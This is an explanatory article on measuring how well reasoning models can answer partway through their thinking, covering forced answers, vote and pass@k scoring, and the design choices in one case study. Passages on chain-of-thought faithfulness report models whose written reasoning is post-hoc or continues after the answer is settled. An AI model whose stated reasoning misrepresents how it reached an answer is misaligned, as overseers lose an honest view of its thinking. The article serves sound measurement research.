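# Majority voting over truncated reasoning traces: measuring what a model can already answer partway through its thinking

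## Reasoning traces, forced answers and majority votes

Majority voting over truncated reasoning traces measures how well a language model can already answer a question partway through its thinking. A researcher lets the model think in writing, cuts the text off at some point, and makes the model answer immediately from the remaining text several times. The researcher then uses the share of correct answers, and whether the most common answer is correct, to estimate how well the model would have done had it stopped thinking there.

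The method needs a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward depended on the format and on whether the final answer was correct, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

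The reasoning trace is the text between the opening and closing thinking markers. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting*, describe the usual layout as a question, an opening marker, lines of reasoning, a closing marker and an answer. They note that traces often exceed 5,000 tokens, compared with a few hundred when an ordinary model is asked to think step by step.

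This layout is convenient for measurement because the closing marker is an ordinary token, so a researcher who controls the model's input can insert it early. The researcher takes a finished trace, picks a cut point and keeps only the prefix before it. The researcher then adds a stop message, which may be the closing marker, a sentence, an answer template or some combination. The experiments in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), for instance, used a cue that begins "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer". Whatever the model writes after the stop message is the answer phase, and the answer it gives there is a forced answer.

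A researcher can also leave out the stop message and let the model keep thinking from the prefix until it answers by itself, which is called a free continuation. This measures what answer the thinking leads to, which may be very different from the answer the model can give using only the prefix.

### Why one prefix gives different answers

At each step, a language model processes all the text so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The decoding method picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a second run from the same text gives the same output, apart from small hardware effects. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability.

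Temperature controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the most probable one. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those probabilities at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the first token's probability approaches 1. The studies below commonly use temperatures between 0.5 and 0.8.

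Each token in the answer phase depends on the tokens before it, so one different sample near the start can change the rest. If one run begins by adding two lengths and another by multiplying them, the two can reach different answers. A prefix therefore gives a distribution over answers, which researchers normally have to estimate by sampling. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) does this with free continuations, sampling 16 independently from each prefix at a temperature of 0.7. With forced answers, the randomness comes only from the answer phase.

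With multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure the distribution over answers without sampling. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of two large open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), prompted the models for a letter, and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. This method works only when the answer is a single token and the model writes nothing before it.

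### Three ways to score the same answers

Suppose a researcher forces eight answers to one problem from one prefix. Four of them are 12, which is correct, three are 15 and one is 9.

The mean accuracy is 4/8, or 0.5. The average over many traces and problems is the mean forced accuracy, the chance that a single forced answer is right. Wang, McInerney and colleagues computed the share of correct answers by randomly sampling 128 forced answers after every line of reasoning. An accuracy curve plots such scores against the cut point. Their curves often flattened early, sometimes within the first 10–20% of the token budget.

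The vote grades only the most common answer, 12, which is correct, so this prefix scores 1. (The literature calls this a "majority vote", although four out of eight is only a plurality.) Vote accuracy, written maj@p for p sampled answers, is how often the winning answer is correct across prefixes and problems. With p = 1, the only answer always wins, so maj@1 equals the mean. The researcher can find the winning answer without an answer key, but needs one to grade it. A single changed answer can also flip the vote. If one of the 12s became a 15, the mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, while the vote would go from right to wrong.

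The last measure, pass@k, is how often at least one of k answers is right. In the toy case pass@8 is 1, and it would still be 1 if seven of the eight answers were wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure over from earlier work on program translation and gave an unbiased way to estimate it. If c of n sampled answers are correct, then

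pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, picked from the n without putting any back, are all wrong. For the toy case this gives 0.5 for pass@1 and 1 − 6/28, about 0.79, for pass@2. From pass@5 on it is exactly 1, since there are only four wrong answers to pick.

But somebody has to know which of the k answers is correct. Chen and colleagues liken pass@k to the score of an oracle that has seen the tests and picks the best sample. A version of Codex, their program-writing model, produced at least one working program for 77.5% of 164 problems when it had 100 tries at each. Without the oracle, they had to choose one of the 100 without running the tests, and taking the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. A single try solved 37.7%.

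Pass@k is misleading when a question has few options, because blind guessing among four choices already gives a pass@8 of about 0.90. A high pass@k after a trace is cut therefore shows only that the right answer has some probability, and the model may still hardly ever give it.

### Where the vote and the cut come from

Voting is the older half of the method. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). At the time, models reasoned in writing because the prompt contained a few worked examples, and researchers usually decoded the reasoning greedily. Wang and colleagues instead independently sampled 40 complete chains of thought per question, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer.

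They justified this with the hypothesis that correct chains, even when they take different approaches, reach the same answer more often than faulty chains do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B gained only 3.2 points, from a base of 4.1%. Weighting each vote by the chain's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference (74.1% for PaLM), because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

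Self-consistency improves answers without extra training, a second model or labelled data, but it needs questions whose answers can be compared for equality. It still helps with reasoning models. Guo and colleagues report that voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used truncation for a different purpose in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to test whether a model's written reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is already inevitable. Using a chat model with 175 billion parameters, they collected 100 chains of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards. They cut each chain after every sentence, starting with none, and asked the model each time for the single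 most likely answer. Then they counted how often that answer matched the one from the complete chain. If the answer already matches after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably had little effect on it.

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, which fits the idea that a more capable model needs the reasoning less often.

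Lanham and colleagues measured how often the model's answer agreed with its own final answer, not how often it was correct. If the complete trace in the toy case had ended in 15, agreement would be 3/8 and accuracy 4/8. The two measures also differed in their results on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service examination. Truncating the reasoning changed the answers more than on any other task except AQuA, but accuracy was 42% without the reasoning and 43% with it, so nearly as many answers must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

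Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, took a majority vote over several forced answers from the same prefix and scored the winner for correctness. This vote can average out random errors in the answer phase, but not mistakes in the prefix, because every answer inherits them. If the trace misread the question before the cut, eight answers can agree and all be wrong. In self-consistency, the chains are independent from the first word, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others.

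### What a correct forced answer could mean

When the model answers correctly after a cut, it may already have had the answer, worked it out quickly after the stop message, or guessed. The score alone cannot distinguish these cases. A mean of 0.5 could come from a model that has narrowed four options down to two and picks between them at random, or from one that finishes the calculation in the answer phase half the time.

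Blind guessing is the easiest of these to quantify. It yields 25% with four options and almost nothing on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Informed guessing is harder to bound, and so is knowledge the model has before it starts thinking. The obvious check is to force an answer from an empty prefix. The chat model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 96% without reasoning on the easier of the two ARC science sets, so a correct answer there after any cut is no evidence about the trace. On AQuA, reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies the same check to a model that forecasts events. The answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of the test questions, and reasoning added 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on questions like those in its training.

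It is harder to tell whether the model already had the answer or worked it out quickly when forced to respond, because forcing an answer gives it some further computation. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, forced answers predicted the model's final choice well from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved gradually. They took the MMLU-Redux result as a sign that the model has its answer early and goes on writing as if it did not. They also acknowledge that the model runs a few forward passes, each producing one token, before the forced answer appears, and can use them to combine information in the prefix. A few passes add little computation, but if the answer phase has room for several paragraphs, a correct answer may depend more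 on the new text than on the prefix.

These readings lead to different conclusions from the same result. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, nearly half of the originally correct solutions were still correct when the researchers kept only the first quarter of the trace. If the model already had those answers by that point, it didn't need the other three quarters of the trace to reach them. If it worked them out after the stop message, it did need some of the discarded reasoning and repeated it in the answer phase.

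## The original measurement, step by step

In a case study published in March 2025, Qu and colleagues asked whether each further stretch of a reasoning model's thinking brings it closer to the right answer. Final-answer accuracy can't show this, because a model that could have answered after 1,000 tokens but wrote 8,000 gets the same score as one that needed all 8,000. So they cut the traces at regular intervals, forced answers at every cut, and tracked how accuracy changed along the trace.

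### The problems and the traces

The model they studied, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, has open weights and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 generated.

Most of the analysis uses 40 problems from *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,428 competition mathematics problems, each rated for difficulty between 0 and 10. Some ratings came from a competition mathematics website, and OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the rest from examples. Qu and colleagues chose ten problems at each of the levels 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5. o1-mini, the strongest of the 15 models that Gao and colleagues tested in 2024, solved 63% of the problems between levels 3 and 5 and 49% of those between 5 and 7.

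Qu and colleagues wanted problems of medium difficulty because a model that always fails or always succeeds on a problem can't show progress on it. They repeated the analysis on all 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, for which DeepSeek had reported R1's score. DeepSeek had not reported a score for Omni-MATH.

They sampled three kinds of output:

| Output | Model | Samples | Temperature | Token limit |
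|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4 per problem | 0.7 | 8,192 |
| Forced answers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 8 per prefix | 0.7 | 4,096 |
| Direct answers | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32 per problem | 0.7 | 8,192 |

This gives 160 traces on Omni-MATH and 120 on the AIME. The direct answers serve as a baseline. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is built on the same base model, but its developers trained it to write an ordinary worked solution, without the checking and backtracking that make up much of a reasoning trace.

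### Splitting a trace into episodes

Qu and colleagues divided each trace into episodes rather than cutting it at fixed token counts. An episode is a stretch of thinking in which the model follows one line of thought before switching to another.

Blank lines split the trace into steps, so a step is roughly a paragraph. A step opens a new episode if it begins with one of six phrases: "Wait", "But wait", "But hold on", "Alternatively", a question about whether the problem can be approached differently, or an announcement that the model will double-check. For example, a trace has three episodes if the model spends five paragraphs factoring a polynomial, then four redoing the work, starting with "Wait, the sign is wrong", and then three trying a substitution, the first of which begins with "Alternatively".

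Each episode must also be at least three steps long, which prevents a run of trivial episodes. Qu and colleagues don't explain how they merged short episodes, but presumably a second "Wait" one paragraph after the first doesn't start a new one. The method only matches words, so a "Wait" that corrects an error counts the same as one that rechecks a sum for the third time. The phrases are also based on how R1 writes, so another model would need a different list.

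Some traces contain dozens of episodes, so forcing an answer after each one would take a lot of compute. They instead cut the traces after every fifth episode on Omni-MATH and every third on the AIME.

### Forcing the answers

At each cut, they kept the question and the prefix and added a stop message. The message begins with "Time is up." and a first-person sentence, written as if the model had decided, given the time spent and the approaches tried, to "formulate a final answer based on what I already have". It then has the marker that closes the thinking, a bold heading that announces a step-by-step explanation and answer, and the number 1 to start a numbered list. The model continues from there.

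Qu and colleagues chose this wording because they had noticed that R1 wrote similar statements itself when a solution became extremely long, then closed its thinking and answered. They found that stopping the model early required a sentence of this kind, and hoped that a familiar one would end the thinking naturally without damaging the model's abilities. They didn't report comparing it with other stop messages.

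They then sampled eight answers from every prefix. An Omni-MATH trace with 45 episodes has nine cuts, so it needs 72 forced answers. If every answer ran to the token limit, together they would take about 295,000 tokens, 36 times the length of the longest permitted trace.

Qu and colleagues don't say how to decide that two answers are the same or how to handle ties, so anyone repeating the study has to settle both. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to compare. For Omni-MATH, Gao and colleagues found that models write correct answers in too many formats for fixed rules to check, so they used GPT-4o as the judge. Ties matter most in a vote between two answers, because any disagreement is a tie. Qu's team later released a model, CMU-AIRe's *MRT-online*, whose training also forces short answers at the ends of episodes. The training repository named on its model card is a starting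 point for code.

### The metric and the regret behind it

Qu and colleagues write their metric as [maj@p]_j, where j is the number of episodes in the prefix and p is the number of forced answers in the vote. For example, [maj@8]_10 is the vote accuracy with eight forced answers after the first ten episodes. [maj@1]_j is the mean forced accuracy after j episodes. They computed the metric for p = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

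The metric stands in for a quantity that they cared about more, the cumulative regret. In reinforcement learning, regret is the reward that a learner misses by not acting in the best possible way, added up over time. Qu and colleagues treat the episodes of a trace as the learner's successive attempts and define

Δ_k^μ(x; π) = E_{z ~ π(·|x)} [ Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} ( J_r(x; π*_j) − J_r(x; μ(·|x, z_{0:j})) ) ].

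The symbols mean the following:

- x is the problem, and π is the model that thinks about it.
- z is a trace that π writes for x, and k is the number of episodes in it.
- z_{0:j} is the prefix with the first j episodes, which is empty when j = 0. (Their text also writes it as z_{0:j−1}.)
- μ is whatever turns a prefix into an answer. They call it the meta-prover policy. In the case study it is the same model as π, after the stop message.
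- r is the reward for an answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. J_r is the expected reward, which is simply the probability of a correct answer.
- π*_j is the comparator, the best model that anyone could make by fine-tuning the same base model, when it has j episodes to work with.
- E stands for the average over the traces that π might write.

Each term of the sum is therefore the gap between the best achievable accuracy after j episodes and the accuracy of a forced answer at that point. Suppose the comparator's accuracy is 0.9 from the start. A model whose forced accuracy goes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 has gaps of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, so its regret reaches 0.9 and stays there however long it thinks. A model stuck at 0.3 adds 0.6 with every episode, reaching a regret of 2.4 after four. The rate of growth matters because steady growth means the extra episodes aren't closing the gap.

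Only the second term can be estimated, using forced answers, because nobody knows π*_j. Finding it would mean searching through every model that fine-tuning could produce and proving that no other does better. According to the paper's project page, anyone who had such a model wouldn't need to train another. Qu and colleagues therefore plotted the accuracy itself against j, which gives evidence about the gap but not its size. If accuracy rises quickly, the model is probably closing the gap. If it is flat while some simple alternative does better with the same tokens, the gap is probably real.

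Later in the paper, where they compare models they trained themselves, they do report regret, using substitutes for the comparator. One substitute is an imaginary model with perfect accuracy from the first episode. The regret per token is then the average distance between the accuracy curve and 1, so it only summarises the curve. Another substitute is the better of two measured scores, one from a vote at an earlier cut and the other from a single forced answer at a later cut. Regret is then above zero wherever stopping early and voting would have beaten further thinking, which is close to the question in the case study.

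### Short traces improved and long ones stalled

Qu and colleagues grouped the traces by total number of episodes and averaged the results within each group. Their main results are for Omni-MATH traces with 6–10, 26–30 and 41–45 episodes. In each plot, one curve shows mean forced accuracy at successive cuts against the number of tokens used. A dashed line branches off at each cut to show the accuracy of stopping there and voting over an increasing number of answers. All the answers share one prefix, so voting adds only the tokens in the extra answers. Readers can therefore compare thinking further and answering once with stopping and voting, starting from the same point and using the same number of tokens.

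On the traces with 6–10 episodes, thinking further raised accuracy with each new group of episodes, and raised it faster than voting or taking more samples from the direct model did.

On the traces with 41–45 episodes, accuracy no longer rose with each addition and sometimes fell. A vote at an earlier cut did much better than continuing to think, and the direct baseline also beat the long traces. Qu and colleagues report these results in curves and words, without an exact figure for how much better the vote was.

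They found this surprising. Voting requires no new knowledge, since every answer comes from the same model and the same prefix. In a trace of more than 40 episodes, the model has plenty of room to work out an answer several times and keep the most common one. In their reading, the model already had the information it needed for a better answer but failed to use it when it thought for longer. They blame training that rewards only the final answer. When a trace succeeds, such training reinforces every episode equally, whether or not it helped. The method they propose rewards each episode for the accuracy it adds.

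The stall and the unused information are separate claims that rest on different evidence. Forced accuracy alone shows the stall. The evidence for unused information is the vote, but a vote could beat a single answer at every cut even on a trace where thinking helped steadily. Comparing votes of equal size at different cuts, such as [maj@8]_10 and [maj@8]_40, is the best test of whether further thinking helps. If their accuracies are level too, the later episodes did not improve the vote either.

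A model may also be unable to run the same vote inside its trace. The eight forced answers are independent once the prefix is fixed, because none is generated with another in its context. Within a trace, the second attempt depends on the first. A model that has just written 15 may well reach 15 again for that reason, which would make a count of its attempts less informative than a count of eight separate samples.

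The case study provides little evidence about the cause. DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for correct answers, but trained the 32-billion-parameter model only to imitate R1's output, without reinforcement learning. The smaller model may have inherited the problem from R1, or the imitation training may have introduced it. Telling these apart would require repeating the measurement on models that differ only in how they were rewarded.

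### What the design leaves open

The eight groups from 6–10 to 41–45 episodes are small, averaging at most 20 of the 160 Omni-MATH traces each. The four traces of each problem probably have similar lengths, so a group of 20 might come from little more than five problems.

Scores from so few problems and samples are also unstable. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran the same 32-billion-parameter model and three smaller ones on the 2024 AIME and two other benchmarks, using the average of 64 passes as the reference. Averages over fewer passes differed more from it, and even those over 32 passes were generally about one percentage point off. Qu and colleagues had only four traces per problem. Forcing eight answers per prefix reduces the noise from the answer phase, but not the noise from the choice of problems or from which traces were sampled. The shape of a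 curve is somewhat more reliable than its height, because every point comes from the same traces and an unusually hard problem lowers all of them together. A dip of a few points between two cuts could still be chance.

Grouping traces by number of episodes is a bigger difficulty. Researchers can count a trace's episodes only after the model has written it, and the count depends partly on how the work went. A model that finds a convincing answer tends to stop, so the traces that reach 41 episodes are disproportionately ones where it hadn't found one. *TrimR* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in QwQ-32B, another open-weight reasoning model. Its answers to easier questions were brief and highly accurate, but on hard ones it could produce up to 140 long and incorrect thoughts. One would therefore expect this selection to cause some flatness in the 41–45 group, even if thinking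 longer helps on a typical problem.

The result also does not directly show when to stop a trace, because nobody can tell at episode 20 whether it will end at 25 or at 45. A rule such as "stop after 20 episodes and vote" would apply to every trace that gets that far, including those about to reach the right answer. To judge the rule, a researcher would have to average over all of these traces, but the 41–45 group contains only the ones for which stopping looks best in hindsight.

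The limit of 8,192 tokens also makes the results harder to interpret, because this model often needs more. Lin and colleagues ran it 240 times on the 2024 AIME with a limit of about 30,000 tokens, and it used 3.25 million tokens in total, or roughly 13,500 per run. For the average to be that high under that limit, at least about a quarter of the runs must have gone past 8,192. Qu and colleagues don't say what they did with traces that hit their limit. If they kept those traces, some curves end in the middle of an unfinished solution, and accuracy could have risen again later.

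The token limit also changes what an episode count means. A trace with 41 episodes must average no more than 200 tokens per episode to fit into 8,192 tokens. If two traces both run to the limit, one with 15 episodes and the other with 45, they contain the same amount of thinking, but the model interrupted itself more often in the second. So the groups may differ partly in how erratic the thinking was rather than in how long it was.

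The comparison with direct answers is weaker than the one with the vote. Qu and colleagues scored the direct model by pass@k, with k up to 32, but scored the forced answers by a vote, which needs no oracle to choose the answer. Beyond k = 1, the two curves therefore measure different things. They already had 32 direct answers to each problem, and a vote over those would have shown whether the long traces really do worse than a model that doesn't think at length.

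Finally, the model can keep reasoning before it gives a forced answer in this study. The answer phase may run to 4,096 tokens, half the limit for the trace itself, and the stop message begins a numbered explanation for the model to complete. An example in the paper's appendix asks for the probability that a random point in a 2008-by-2009 rectangle satisfies x > 2y. The trace is cut just after the model has written down the integral it needs, but before it has evaluated it. In the answer phase, the model evaluates the integral, gets 1004 squared, and simplifies the fraction to 502/2009, which is correct. A vote over eight such answers therefore combines eight separate attempts to finish the calculation, and part of its advantage over further thinking may come from that extra work.

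## Choosing the cut points, the stop message and the scoring

Qu and colleagues could have set up almost every step of their measurement differently. Some of these choices affect only how much compute the measurement takes, but others change what the accuracy curve means.

### Access to the trace

The tester must be able to put a partial trace back into the model's turn and let the model continue it. Open weights always allow this, and a hosted service may too. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) resumed cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own interface and from three other open-weight models through a cloud service.

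Closed models are harder to stop partway through their reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that the interfaces to these models did not support it. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini with separate thinking fields inside its answer, but warn that this is not a faithful substitute. The limitation seems to have remained in October 2026, when Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, cut traces only on open models. For seven closed models, they varied the effort level or the thinking budget instead. Each setting produces a new trace, so the comparison can't show what a model could do with a given prefix.

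The prefix also has to reach the model unchanged. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, copied the prefix's tokens directly. If a program converts the tokens to text and back, the same text may split into different tokens, and the model then continues from a token sequence it didn't generate.

### Where to cut

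The simplest scheme cuts after fixed numbers of tokens. Kou and colleagues used cuts from 0 to 2,048 tokens, while Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, forced an answer every 64 tokens. A live system can also use this scheme, and each point on the curve corresponds to a known number of tokens. But many cuts fall in the middle of a sentence. One of Kou and colleagues' prefixes, on whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good description, breaks off right after "maybe the answer is No", though the model answered yes. Also, a 900-token trace has no 2,048-token prefix. If such short traces drop out of the average, the right-hand end of the curve describes only questions with long traces.

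Cutting at fractions of the finished trace avoids this, since every trace contributes to every point. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut at each tenth from 10% to 90%. Wu and colleagues also preferred fractions, because trace lengths vary so much between models and problems. They found consistent trends when they cut at sentence ends or fixed token counts instead. A live system cannot use fractions, because the length of the trace is unknown until it ends. The same fraction can also cover very different amounts of thinking. In Guan and colleagues' data, one Qwen model averaged 19,064 thinking tokens on AIME problems, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B averaged 1,400 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The first tenth is therefore about 1,900 tokens for the Qwen model and 140 for GPT-OSS-20B.

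Cutting at the end of a sentence or paragraph keeps the prefix readable. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) uses sentence ends that a program can recognise from the text so far, so the method is suitable for live use. Guan and colleagues split the trace at blank lines, then merge pieces to get steps of similar size. They divide the trace's length in tokens by 256 to get a target number of steps, and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring pieces with the fewest combined tokens until they reach it. A 2,560-token trace gets ten steps and eleven cut points, including the empty prefix. Because the target depends on the total length, this method also needs the finished trace.

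Cutting at phrases that mark a change of approach, as Qu and colleagues did, follows the content of the reasoning most closely. Zhai and colleagues combine such phrases with paragraph breaks. Their list is broader, with words such as "So" and "Therefore", and they merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. Each resulting piece is a single step in an argument, and correct traces on MATH-500 averaged between 21 and 62 pieces, depending on the model.

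Finer cuts locate a change more precisely but take more compute. Guan and colleagues' 92,448 traces contain about 577 million thinking tokens, so cutting every 256 tokens and forcing 16 answers at each cut would produce roughly 37 million answers.

Any set of cut points should include the empty prefix and the complete trace, because a researcher can check both against ordinary answers. Guan and colleagues found that forced answers after the complete trace were 72.3% correct on average, against 71.8% for the models' original answers. Forced answers from the empty prefix averaged 36.3%, against 37.4% when a prompt asked for a direct answer. Some individual gaps were larger. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 24% on the AIME from the empty prefix and 30% with the direct prompt. The layout of the empty prefix also matters. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) writes it as an opening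 marker, a blank line and a closing marker, to match the format of the other cuts.

### What to write at the cut

Suppose the question is "A hall has 14 rows of 12 seats, and the staff remove 9 seats. How many remain?" The researcher cuts the trace before the model does the subtraction, after "14 rows of 12 make 168 seats. The staff remove 9." The table shows three stop messages, with invented continuations.

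| Stop message | Text added to the prefix | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Bare token | The end-of-thinking marker | "The hall starts with 168 seats. Removing 9 leaves 159." |
| Sentence | "Time is up, so I'll answer with what I have", then the marker | "The answer is 159." |
| Answer template | The marker, "The final answer is" and an opened box | "159" or "168" |

The bare token adds the least text that the model didn't write. It leaves the form of the answer open, so the model can write out the missing subtraction, but it may also keep reasoning at length. A sentence gives a reason for stopping, which makes the break less abrupt but may influence the answer. The template leaves room only for a number, so the model must do the subtraction without writing it out, and it may instead repeat the last total it wrote.

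Stop messages give different reasons for stopping. Qwen3's own stop phrase mentions the user's limited time, so Kou and colleagues also ran the bare marker to control for time pressure, and got similar results at 1,024 tokens. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) has the model announce success, with "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", before an opened box. At an early cut this may well be false, leaving the model to continue from a claim its reasoning doesn't support. The same study uses a second wording to test how sensitive its results are, which is a sensible precaution for any stop message because the wording can change the answer, especially early in a trace.

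A template also has to suit the type of question. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes the prompts used by DEER, a stopping rule that cuts a trace when the model is confident in a trial answer. DEER normally adds the heading "Final Answer" and a box, but on the multiple-choice set GPQA-Diamond it uses "I believe the final answer, rather than the option, is", presumably so that the model gives the content of the answer instead of a letter.

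In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn the model in the prompt that "Time's Up!" will signal an early stop, then insert those words shortly before the token budget runs out. This worked better than cutting the output off at the budget and searching it for an answer, because an unfinished trace often doesn't state one. But a warning can change the trace itself, for example by making the model hurry, so researchers shouldn't pool warned and unwarned traces.

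### How long the answer may be

The right limit on the answer phase depends on the question. Limits range from 20 tokens for DEER's trial answers to the 4,096 that Qu and colleagues allowed.

Mo and colleagues allow 32 tokens for the answer, which is enough for a short answer and little else. This limit measures what the model can answer immediately, and each test uses few enough tokens to repeat often. But a 32-token answer after every 64 tokens of thinking can add up to half as many tokens as the trace itself contains, so Mo and colleagues subtract these tokens from any saving they report.

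Wang and Zhu allow 64 tokens after an opened box, which tests much the same thing but leaves room for a longer expression. They stop at the first closing brace, which works for a whole number. Taken literally, though, this rule would cut off a LaTeX fraction after its numerator, because the numerator has its own closing brace. A script should count opening and closing braces instead.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the score measures how well the model does if it stops thinking at the cut point and writes a full solution. Guan and colleagues use the same limit as Qu and colleagues, and their models averaged only 3,678 thinking tokens on MATH-500, so an answer could be longer than a typical trace. These models solved 69% of MATH-500 from an empty prefix, while Wang and Zhu's models solved only 21–34% even with the first tenth of the trace. The two studies used different models and stop messages,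 so the token limit can't account for the whole gap. Still, the two figures should not both be read as accuracy near the start of the trace.

The token limit must also fit the stop message, because after a bare end-of-thinking token the model will often use up 32 tokens before it states its answer. A study can also use more than one limit. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, in its version of DEER, allows 20 tokens for a trial answer and 64 for the final one.

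### Scoring the outputs

A program has to find an answer before it can grade it. Wu and colleagues print an example from a small Qwen3 model, on a question about ages. After an opened box, the model wrote 12, then an explanation that ended in a second box with 24. The first box contains the immediate answer, and the last contains the answer after more reasoning. The first box is the better choice after a template, but it can be badly wrong after a bare token, because models box intermediate results before the final answer. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), scoring the first box lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 77.8%.

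The program also has to recognise different forms of the same answer, and in a vote it must do so before counting. If five outputs are 1/2, 0.5, "one half", 0.4 and 0.4, a count of exact spellings picks 0.4, although three of the five equal one half. Wang and Zhu compared mathematical answers with the algebra program SymPy, but fixing a bug in the code that removed the stop message from the outputs still reversed 90 grades. Strict format rules cause similar errors. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually gave a direct answer without the box that the prompt asked for. A strict scorer rejected these answers, so its score measured the model's formatting.

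Ties also need a rule. If one of two answers is right, the vote scores 0 when ties count as wrong, and 0.5 on average when the program picks one at random. Picking at random makes maj@2 equal to maj@1, so counting ties as wrong makes a vote between two answers score lower than a single answer whenever the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

### When there is no valid answer

Some outputs contain no usable answer. Guan and colleagues count these as wrong and always divide by 16, the number of answers they forced. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* also counts invalid answers as errors.

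Kou and colleagues could not do this, because their questions had no wrong answer. They studied how models interpret "some" and "or". A listener who hears "Some boys play" may conclude that not all of them do, or may take the sentence literally, which leaves open that all do. Kou and colleagues tracked how often a model drew the first conclusion as its trace went on, and kept a trace only if every prefix gave a valid answer. For "some", this rule removed 1,163 of Qwen3.5-9B's traces and left 637. Each cut adds a chance of losing the trace, so with eight cuts, an independent failure rate of 12% per cut would be enough to remove about that many. Kou and colleagues call the resulting curve indicative only. They left out another model's curve because 39–54% of its answers after short prefixes were invalid.

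The choice can reverse the direction of a curve. Suppose a researcher forces 100 answers at each of four cuts:

| Cut (tokens) | Correct | Wrong | Invalid | Accuracy, invalid counted as wrong | Accuracy, invalid dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 30% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 18 | 40 | 42% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 52 | 28 | 20 | 52% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy doubles with further thinking if invalid answers count as wrong, but falls steadily if they are excluded. The fall could occur because the model gives valid answers early only on easy questions, so harder ones enter the average later. The rise may partly reflect the model getting better at the format. Kou and colleagues instead dropped every trace that gave an invalid answer at any cut. This keeps the same traces at every cut, but the curve then describes only traces that always gave a valid answer.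 The safest course is to count invalid answers as wrong and plot their share at each cut beside the accuracy.

With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can prevent invalid answers by allowing the model to produce only a single token from the valid option letters, as *The Calibration Floor* (2026) does in one control. This doesn't work for free-form mathematics, where nobody can list the possible answers, and it turns a missing answer into a guess. In a vote, the program can treat an invalid output as an abstention or as a candidate of its own. If five of eight outputs are blank, two are 12 and one is 15, then 12 wins if blanks are abstentions, but the vote returns no answer if blank counts as a candidate.

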